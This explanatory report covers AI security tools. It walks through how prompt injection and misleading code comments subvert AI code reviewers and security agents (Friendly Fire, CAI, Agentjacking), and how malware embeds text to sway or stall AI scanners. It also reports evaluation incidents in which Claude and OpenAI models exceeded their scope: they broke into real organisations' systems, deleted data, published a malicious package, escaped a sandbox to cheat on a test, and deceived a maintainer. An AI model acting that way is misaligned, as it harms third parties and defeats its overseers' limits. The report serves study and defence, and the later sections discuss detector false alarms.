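The checker that failed every time uses a debate between models. One model looks for flaws, another defends the code as its author would, and a panel decides. The debate was meant to reduce false positives, but it also let the defending model use the attacker's comment in its argument. In 30% of the successful attacks, the flaw-finding model still objected, and the defending model cited the comment until the panel dismissed the objection.

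These comments give the model false evidence, whereas an ordinary prompt injection gives it instructions. They are hard to stop by telling the model to treat comments as data, because a false statement can still mislead the model when it is read as data. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that instructions in the prompt gave little protection and sometimes raised the attacker's success rate. Running a separate analysis of the code without its comments helped more. The best defence used another model to delete every comment whose claim it couldn't verify from the visible code. Deleting all comments is a poor solution, since honest ones help models find flaws.

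Other evidence suggests this attack is getting harder. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites research showing that leading models have become resilient to adversarial comments. The checkers in *ALIBI* ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two specialised models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the attacker could query them freely and read their reasoning. Stronger models that keep their reasoning private might do better. However, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* also reports experiments in which models' security verdicts shifted with ordinary context that nobody wrote to deceive them.

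### Agents that run what they read

The most serious case is a security agent that can run commands, since a planted message could give the attacker control of the agent's computer. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning demonstrated this on Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open framework for security agents, which Mayoral-Vilches helped create. They asked an agent to examine a web server they controlled. The server's page announced a vulnerability and included a disguised command, presented as a way to exploit it, that would have connected the agent's computer to the attacker.

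Fourteen variants of the attack were tried ten times each. Every variant worked at least once, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 70% when the message was in a comment to 100% when the page gave the command directly. The attacks took about 20 seconds on average.

CAI already wrapped text from outside servers in a label with an instruction to treat it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label backfired by making the page look vetted, though they don't test that explanation. Whether or not they are right, the attack fitted the agent's job, because the agent's instructions were to exploit vulnerabilities where possible and there appeared to be one on the page.

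They then built a defence with four layers. The first runs the agent in a sandbox. The second searches incoming web pages for signs of injection, and the third stops the agent from saving scripts that contain disguised commands. The fourth uses pattern-matching rules and an AI model to check the agent's inputs and outputs. None of the 140 attempts succeeded against this defence. It added about 12 milliseconds of delay and wrongly blocked fewer than one in a thousand harmless actions.

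It's hard to know how well this result generalises, because the same people wrote the attacks and the defence. One of the filters looks for a particular phrase that appears in their own attack messages, and an attacker could easily choose other words. The paper reports only the combined result, so readers can't tell how much each layer contributed. Even if the 14 variants were a random sample of everything attackers might try, a defence that let through 19% of attacks would stop all 14 about one time in twenty.

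Defences hardened against known attacks may still fail against new ones. McFadden and colleagues hardened malware detectors against half of their code fragments, and the detectors failed badly against an attacker who had all of them. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call their own defence fragile and expect new model abilities to open ways around it. The sandbox is probably the layer most likely to hold up against new wording, because it can contain the damage without recognising the attack, although an attacker may find a way out of it.

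### Friendly Fire

CAI is a specialised framework, but the same problem affects widely used products. On July 8, 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack called Friendly Fire on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and review software. Companies increasingly use these agents to check strangers' open-source code before relying on it.

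Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a library for looking up map coordinates, and added a harmful program along with a decoy that made the program look legitimate. They also edited the project's documentation to recommend a script as a routine security check. The script launched the harmful program. They then asked each agent to test the project's security. The agent read the documentation, treated the script as part of the job and ran it without asking the user. Both agents were in a mode that approves commands automatically if a separate model classifies them as safe.

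Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code and ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the project contained any prompt injections, neither found one.

The AI Now Institute gives no success rate, and Milanov and Khlaaf write only that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", so the study shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The study also ends once the harmful program starts. The Hacker News (2026) adds that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind, and that the tested set-up had no sandbox between the agent and the computer. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, argues that the product's default sandbox would interrupt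 the attack. The AI Now Institute expects sandboxes to help only partly, and points to two flaws found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026.

A few weeks earlier, Claude Code had stopped a cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of jqwik, a software-testing tool, hid an order in its code telling AI agents to delete the project. Friendly Fire instead offered the agent a plausible way to do what the user had asked. In the log and network experiments, blunt orders also did worse than claims that fit the situation.

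Planted text can also come from outside the code under review, as in a related attack called Agentjacking. The security firm Tenet put a fake bug report into Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, and coding agents that read the report ran the attacker's code. The Hacker News reports an 85% success rate for the attack.

### What the companies did next

The AI Now Institute told both companies about Friendly Fire, although the attack fell outside their formal programmes for reporting flaws. Neither had answered a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* appeared, and neither seems to have published a fix for this attack since. The AI Now Institute says no model update can fix it.

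Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes an outside expert, Eljan Mahammadli of the firm Polygraf AI, who agrees that the problem is a property of how these systems handle language. But he disagrees that it rules out defensive use, and blames set-ups in which one process can read untrusted text, run commands and reach sensitive systems.

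The claim that no update can help is too strong, because training seems able to defeat familiar types of message. Plain orders to ignore instructions once worked well and now mostly fail. A new model might well refuse the geopy script, but training one to refuse every plausible note an attacker could write would be much harder, because legitimate projects also recommend scripts in their documentation.

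Anthropic's Cat Wu has since told Willison (2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*) that, for Claude Code's automatic mode in general, the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and would publish evaluations. Anthropic made the mode the default for new sessions in most plans from August 14.

On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated another attack on the mode, this time with the newer Claude Opus 5. When he asked the agent to summarise a website, it refused to run the attacker's program but wrote its own replacement, which accidentally loaded the attacker's code. Adlam's *Claude Code Auto Mode* notes that each variant succeeded three or four times in five runs, but that five runs are too few to give a reliable rate.

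Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company described auto mode as a convenience that relies on a best-effort classifier, and said real protection comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network connections. This is compatible with Wu's remark if she meant the kinds of attack Anthropic had tested, but a customer who heard only her remark could easily expect a guarantee.

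OpenAI's experience shows why companies can't simply make the automatic reviewer stricter. The day after the AI Now Institute published Friendly Fire, OpenAI released an update to help Codex's reviewer catch dangerous actions. Nothing indicates that the update was a response to the attack. In another post, Vaughan (2026) says the reviewer began to flag ordinary work, such as saving code to a company's own private storage, as data theft. OpenAI withdrew the change.

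### Malware that addresses the scanner

Attackers outside the laboratory have also started writing text aimed at AI tools. Koi Security found a package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code, that posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool. It contained the claim that its code was legitimate and tested. The program never used this text, so its only plausible purpose was to influence a language model examining the file. The Hacker News (2025) reports that someone uploaded the package in February 2024 and that it had 18,988 downloads. The downloads don't show that the text fooled a scanner, and Koi Security's own scanner flagged the package because of it.

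In June 2026, Cohen, a researcher at the security firm JFrog, described a different approach in a new version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public code packages. The file opened with text that resembled classified documents about weapons. The text was meant to make the scanner refuse to analyse the file, rather than declare it clean, by triggering the safety filter that many AI companies place around their models.

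Cohen gave the same file to several models. Claude refused to analyse it in every set-up he tried. Gemini refused when a program sent it the file directly, but analysed it in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running locally read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden malware. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis before the filter replaced it with a refusal. He tested one file on the models as configured that month, and companies often adjust these filters.

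A refusal does little harm if a person sees it and checks the file another way. It becomes dangerous when a company's software treats it as "nothing found" and lets the package through. Cohen recommends sending refused files to other kinds of analysis or to a person. He also suggests treating any text that tries to manipulate a scanner as a warning sign, which is how Koi Security caught its package.

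The trick has limits. SC Media reports that researchers at the firm Socket found similar text, about biological and nuclear weapons, in a variant called Hades. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes their judgement that it "is not a magical bypass against static detection". Rules that look for known patterns, scrambled code or suspicious behaviour still worked. Cohen's sample could be detected without a language model, because the package was supposed to contain only descriptions of data types but ran a program as soon as anyone installed it.

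## Who may use an AI hacking tool, and on which systems?

A security agent can do harm even when nobody has planted instructions in what it reads. Its job is to break into systems, and it may attack one whose owner never agreed to a test. The person directing it may also be a criminal.

### What turns a break-in into a test

Companies have long paid outsiders to attack their systems, a service usually called penetration testing. Testers and criminals use largely the same techniques, but a tester first makes an agreement with the systems' owner, who gives permission in writing. The agreement sets the scope, which means the systems and actions that the test may include. An online shop, for example, might allow attacks on its website but forbid deleting data. It would have to leave out its card payment processor's servers, because it doesn't own them. The agreement also lists reasons to stop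 and a person to call, for instance if a system begins to fail or the tester finds traces of a real intruder.

No testing agreement covers every situation. Human testers fill the gaps from general knowledge, and few would need a rule against attacking an unrelated company that shares the client's name. An AI agent may not fill the gaps in the same way.

### One skill for defenders and attackers

An AI agent that looks for flaws reads a program's code or probes a running system, guesses where it will fail, and often writes a working attack to check the guess. Defenders use the attack to prove that the flaw is real and to test the repair, but attackers can use it to exploit the flaw. A developer therefore can't easily make the agent less useful to attackers without also making it less useful to defenders.

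The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered an August letter about AI and cyber defence whose signatories wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, but predicted more numerous and more complex AI-driven attacks in the months ahead. Even if AI agents keep their hacking skills, developers and users can still control which systems the agents touch and who gives them orders.

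### Seven runs that reached real systems

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. To see what the model can do without the filters that ship with public models, they usually switch them off.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case that it found in a further search of its transcripts. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The exercises, built by the security firm Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Every prompt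 told Claude that it had no internet access, and none stated which systems were in scope.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't get the flag from the practice target, then found a real company with nearly the same name | Downloaded user records and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
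| Claude Mythos 5 | A practice document mentioned a software package that didn't exist | Published a malicious package under that name | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by accident and the command for quitting didn't work | Took administrator control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | The model used up its token budget |

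Anthropic worries most about the Mythos 5 run. The practice document contained instructions for employees to install a package from PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. No package of that name existed, so the model set out to register one, put malicious code in it and wait for the practice company to install it. To open an account it needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

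PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it by then. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The scanner was vulnerable for much the same reason as the Symantec antivirus described earlier.

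### A bad set-up or bad behaviour?

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. A model told that it has no internet access could reasonably assume that everything it reaches is part of the exercise, since good exercises look realistic. Claude did not break out of anything, because the connection was already open, and Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point. Anthropic thought that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

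By September the company had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now named two failings in the models. One was biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively to justify what they were doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

Part of the evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased comes from a comparison Anthropic ran. It showed each result the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in the original run. Early in that run, the model had written that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet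 was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the incident because this reasoning made the attack look harmless.

To test for recklessness, Anthropic replayed the run from chosen moments with edited evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the package, signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to do the same thing.

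Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote plainly that the company was real, but assumed it was in scope because the practice network could reach it. In replays, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time, and 67% when researchers added a record showing a business registered years ago. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data without changing anything. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, the model usually said yes, but when asked who had granted it, the model acknowledged every time that nobody had.

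These replays partly support the July explanation, since plain words about permission changed what the models did. The lack of a rule for stopping also mattered. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to give up without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. Its decision to stop attacking the real company, made without that option, looks lucky, because only 5.5% of replays from that moment ended the same way within ten actions.

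But the effect of a scope instruction fades. When Anthropic inserted a reminder just before a harmful step that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When three turns of the model's own activity came between the reminder and the step, it stopped 40% of the time. These replays began in the middle of an attack, so they don't measure how long a scope stated at the outset would remain effective. Still, they suggest it is risky to rely on a single sentence at the start of a 34-hour run.

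The replication is even harder to explain by operational failures alone. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and measured how often models took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. A faulty set-up can't explain such a wide gap, because all the models faced the same one.

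The rates are poor forecasts because the program that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also stated that the situation was fake in some way, and this time it was right. Anthropic has added the exercise to its pre-release testing, which previously included nothing like it.

Anthropic also found a likely contributor in its own training. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that had a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without those tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls dropping the tasks a mistake. When it later trained an intermediate copy on more tasks of this kind, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10,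 compared with 4.1 for the released model. Fewer questions may make an assistant more pleasant to use, but human testers ask questions to find out whether an unexpected server belongs to the client.

All of this is Anthropic's own account. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation.

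### Two incidents with other set-ups

Agents have also caused trouble when testers made no false statement about internet access, which suggests that such statements are not the only cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one security challenge in July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

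In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task couldn't be solved within its intended scope. The prompt can't be the whole cause, since agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and acted the same way.

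According to OpenAI (2026), its models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They could fetch software packages only through Artifactory, a storage program made by JFrog. Starting on July 8, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them cheat on the test. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had exposed. OpenAI later found that the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

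In this case, the agents created the opening for the attack themselves. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway.

The incidents suggest that an agent's set-up mostly determines how easily it can reach a stranger's system, while what happens next depends on the model's behaviour. A stated scope would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which had never questioned whether it had permission, but it would have done less to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

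Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Every prompt should name the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Testers should write the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoid claims about the environment, which may be false. They should check beforehand that the task has a solution. If a run goes outside its scope, a monitor should end it and alert a person.

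These rules cover much of what a human tester's contract does. In *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, expects more such incidents and similarly thinks the work is increasingly about deciding what authority an agent has and which actions need approval.

### Who gets the strongest tools

Limiting a tool to a set scope protects other people's systems only if the person who sets the scope is honest. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

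A model has no good way to tell a real tester from someone posing as one, since both would type much the same words. Companies have therefore started doing part of the check outside the conversation, by vetting users.

Anthropic sells one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. When it announced that it would release its Astra model, it said that only trusted testers would get the most powerful hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

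The safeguards on the public version seem able to stop a lot. Anthropic ran the filters from Fable 5 and two other models over the transcripts of its first three incidents, and they would have blocked all three incidents. Each filter triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, and each filter flagged more than 40% of turns when the researchers scored only the models' actions.

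The filters probably reacted so early because the instructions described an attack exercise, but a student practising lawfully would describe an exercise the same way. Anthropic leaves these filters out of its own security tests because they flag so much. Its biology safeguards had a similar problem, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update that substantially reduces their false positives.

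Vetting is supposed to return the blocked abilities to people with a good reason to use them. It suits established security firms, which can show who they are and what they do. Independent researchers, students and volunteers who maintain open-source software may find that harder, although some of them look after code that thousands of companies rely on. Even large organisations can get access late. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. By the time the two companies connected, Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models.

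Attackers can use open models too, which anyone can download without being vetted. People can also get into restricted models without approval. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum got into an earlier Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had reportedly used it regularly since, though not for hacking. Vetting probably works best against people who have only a cover story, and less well against a well-funded group that could steal a vetted customer's login.

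Vetting also does nothing about the model's own behaviour. Anthropic gave vetted partners Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI package and most of the AISI actions, without its cyber safeguards. An honest security firm that passes the vetting therefore needs a written scope and a way to halt the agent even more than an ordinary customer does. Anthropic wrote in August that it was developing rules for these partners to match those for its testers.

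### Reporting what the tool finds

Permission to look for software flaws normally comes with a duty to report them. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. OpenAI took the first of these steps with Artifactory. Its agents had used one flaw to gain administrator access in late June, and OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, on July 6. OpenAI restarted its security tests the next day, and the agents soon found and used other flaws. OpenAI reported those too and helped check the patches.

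Testers should also tell anyone whose system they enter by mistake. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. The early Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so the affected party went about seven months without being told.

Flaws in cryptography don't fit the usual practice well. An encryption method often has no single maker who can repair it, because thousands of products use the same mathematics. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, and it published the attacks. Neither attack affected any system in use.

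The two companies made a different choice on December 5, 2026, when they announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies now plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cyber security agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

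Publishing the methods would let attackers use them long before everyone could replace the affected algorithms. But if the methods stay secret, banks won't know which algorithms are weak and so can't decide which systems to change first, and independent cryptographers can't look for a cheaper repair. Telling one government first gives it an advantage over others, and intelligence agencies have used undisclosed flaws for spying. The methods may not stay secret for long anyway. Two companies found them separately, so a third group with a strong enough model might too, and it would have no obligation to tell anyone.

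## Who is harmed when the tool is wrong or sees too much?

An AI security tool can harm people even when nobody attacks it and it stays within its scope. It may flag a harmless person as a threat or collect details of people's lives that the defenders don't need.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hospital's detector examines N events a day, such as logins and opened files, and a share π of them are attacks. The detector catches a share TPR of the attacks (the true positive rate), so it raises N·π·TPR real alarms. It also flags a share FPR of the harmless events (the false positive rate), which adds N·(1−π)·FPR false alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

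share of alarms that are real = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1−π)).

In the earlier example of false positives, with a million events and ten attacks a day, π is 0.00001. A detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 0.1% would raise 9.9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, although the vendor could truthfully advertise that it catches 99% of attacks and clears 99.9% of harmless events.

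Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive by mistake greatly outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector's performance, and the hospital's figures support this.

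| Hospital's detector | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches every attack | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| FPR cut to 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| FPR cut to 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

The simplest way to lower the false positive rate is to raise the detector's threshold, but then it misses more attacks. The hospital can tolerate some misses if an intrusion takes several steps. If an intruder causes ten events and the detector has a 50% chance of catching each, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in a thousand. This assumes the misses are independent, but an intruder who can hide one step can probably hide others. Even so, a detector that catches fewer events could be the better purchase if it raises fewer false alarms.

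### What an alarm should lead to

The right response depends on what it would cost an innocent person. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the harm that acting prevents if it is, and C the harm that acting does if it isn't. On average, acting does more good than harm when

p·L > (1−p)·C.

For an action to pass at p = 1%, L has to be about 100 times C. Asking a night nurse to confirm her login on her phone takes a few seconds, so it passes easily. Locking her account could delay a patient's treatment, so whether that is justified depends on what an intruder could reach. Accusing her of misusing records would hardly ever pass based on one alarm.

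The organisation that chooses the response often doesn't bear the harm it causes. When a bank blocks a payment, it may avoid a loss to fraud, while a customer whose payment was genuine may miss the rent. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the bank's detector catches 90% of fraud and flags 1% of genuine payments, blocking every flagged payment would stop about 11 genuine payments for every fraudulent one. The bank might still save money, because the missed rent doesn't appear in its accounts.

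*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research study, explains that because few users are hackers, most signals from even a good detector may be false alarms. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so the study proposes policies based on waiting time.

Waiting helps if more evidence arrives in the meantime. In the hospital example, a second, independent alarm would raise the chance of a real attack from 1% to about 91%. But false alarms about one person tend to share a cause, so a second alarm may not be independent. If the nurse's night shift triggered the first alarm, it could trigger another tomorrow.

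According to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026), software for the Flock Safety plate-reading cameras used by police in Roseville, California, read a "9" on one man's plate as an "8" and linked his car to a theft or felony at least six times. The alerts continued after he agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be to blame, and the later alerts were no better evidence against him than the first.

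Alarm histories can mislead an employer in the same way. If the hospital has 5,000 staff and the 1,000 false alarms a day fall evenly, the detector will flag each person about 70 times a year. A manager who already suspects someone can find dozens of alarms in that person's records, but would find as many for anyone else.

### The Kenwood High School case

Errors do more harm when the response involves armed police. On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The county's schools use Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's own staff review any alert above a set threshold before passing it on (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

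According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department next validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals receive alerts and cancellations for their information.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
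| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students have since sued, and *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts their version. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the four boys, all of whom are Black, several with guns drawn. The officers made the boys kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. As the officers left, one thanked the boys for not running away, because that "would have been a real problem".

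Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the position and angle of Allen's hand, rather than the packet alone, had set off the alert, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Omnilert had blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026) reports, citing the complaint, that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's reviewers looked at an image before approving the alert.

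School staff then made their own mistakes. The principal opened the original text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She said she noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds. The inspector general's office found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. It also couldn't confirm that the district had trained its principals before switching the system on, because nobody produced attendance logs. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students also fault the officers in their suit, alleging that they had the picture of Allen and didn't examine it before drawing their guns.

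Omnilert told reporters that its system had "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. That is correct in a narrow sense. The design assumes that the software will often be wrong and that people will catch the errors, and three people caught this one within two minutes. But the system had sent the alert to fifteen people, and each of them still had a picture of an apparent gunman, with the correction in a separate message. The software couldn't send the police by itself, but the incident began with its false alert.

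The software's error rate is less certain than the lawsuit suggests. The students' lawyers say more than 99% of alerts are false, but Matthews points out that the inspector general's figures were more specific. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of flagged objects, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police. If both rates cover the same alerts, fewer than 4 in 10,000 flagged objects required a call. The rest weren't all mistakes, since some were replica guns or objects that deserved a second look. Even so, a detector can easily give a 90% rating to a kind of alert that almost never involves a gun, because the rating reflects how much the image looks like a gun, while the chance that a gun is present also depends on how few students carry one.

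A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where the police had found him. The four students want damages and a court order barring the district from using the system until it has proper procedures. The court has not yet ruled on their claims. Omnilert apologised and defended its system's sensitivity, saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome".

Omnilert is being sued over a handgun its software allegedly failed to flag in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old killed a 16-year-old girl. According to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, a survivor alleges that the company knew or should have known about limits that depend on camera placement, angle and lighting. Omnilert therefore has good reason to set a low threshold for alerts. But lowering the threshold can't detect a gun that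 the cameras can't see, so beyond some point extra sensitivity only adds false alerts.

TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off Wi-AI, a weapons detector it had agreed to help train, because the detector kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

Several US cities use microphones and software to detect gunshots. *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (Tuccille, 2026), an opinion column, cites a think-tank report that counted more than 40,000 unproductive police deployments in Chicago in under two years, which took over 20,000 patrol hours. The report puts "false-positive rates" in major cities above 80%. That appears to be the share of alerts that were unproductive, which differs from the FPR in the formula, and some of those alerts may have been real shots that left no evidence.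 Even so, people on the street met officers who had come expecting gunfire.

### Errors that fall unevenly

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that night staff cause 100,000 of the hospital's million daily events, and that the detector wrongly flags 500 of those and 500 of the 900,000 daytime events. The overall FPR is still 0.1%, as the vendor advertised, but a night worker's activity is nine times as likely to raise a false alarm as a day worker's.

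Complaints to Maryland's inspector general included a claim that Omnilert's software targets students of colour more than others. The office concluded that the system "did not show any bias". The Banner reports that this is because the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. Omnilert now cites the finding in its defence.

The finding doesn't show that error rates are equal. A detector that never uses race could still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for example if cameras record less contrast between their hands and a dark object in evening light. To find out, someone would have to film people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same places and compare the false alerts.

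Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. No one can tell from one incident or from any test of the software. The county could learn more from its records of the thousands of alerts it has received. In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that schools monitor these systems' errors and publish the outcomes.

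Some vendors have claimed equal treatment without evidence for it. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The agency alleged that the company had no evidence for this claim, or for its claim that the software was among the most accurate on the market. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* notes that NIST test results also undermined the claims. IntelliVision had said it trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people. The FTC's final order bars the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy.

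### What the records reveal

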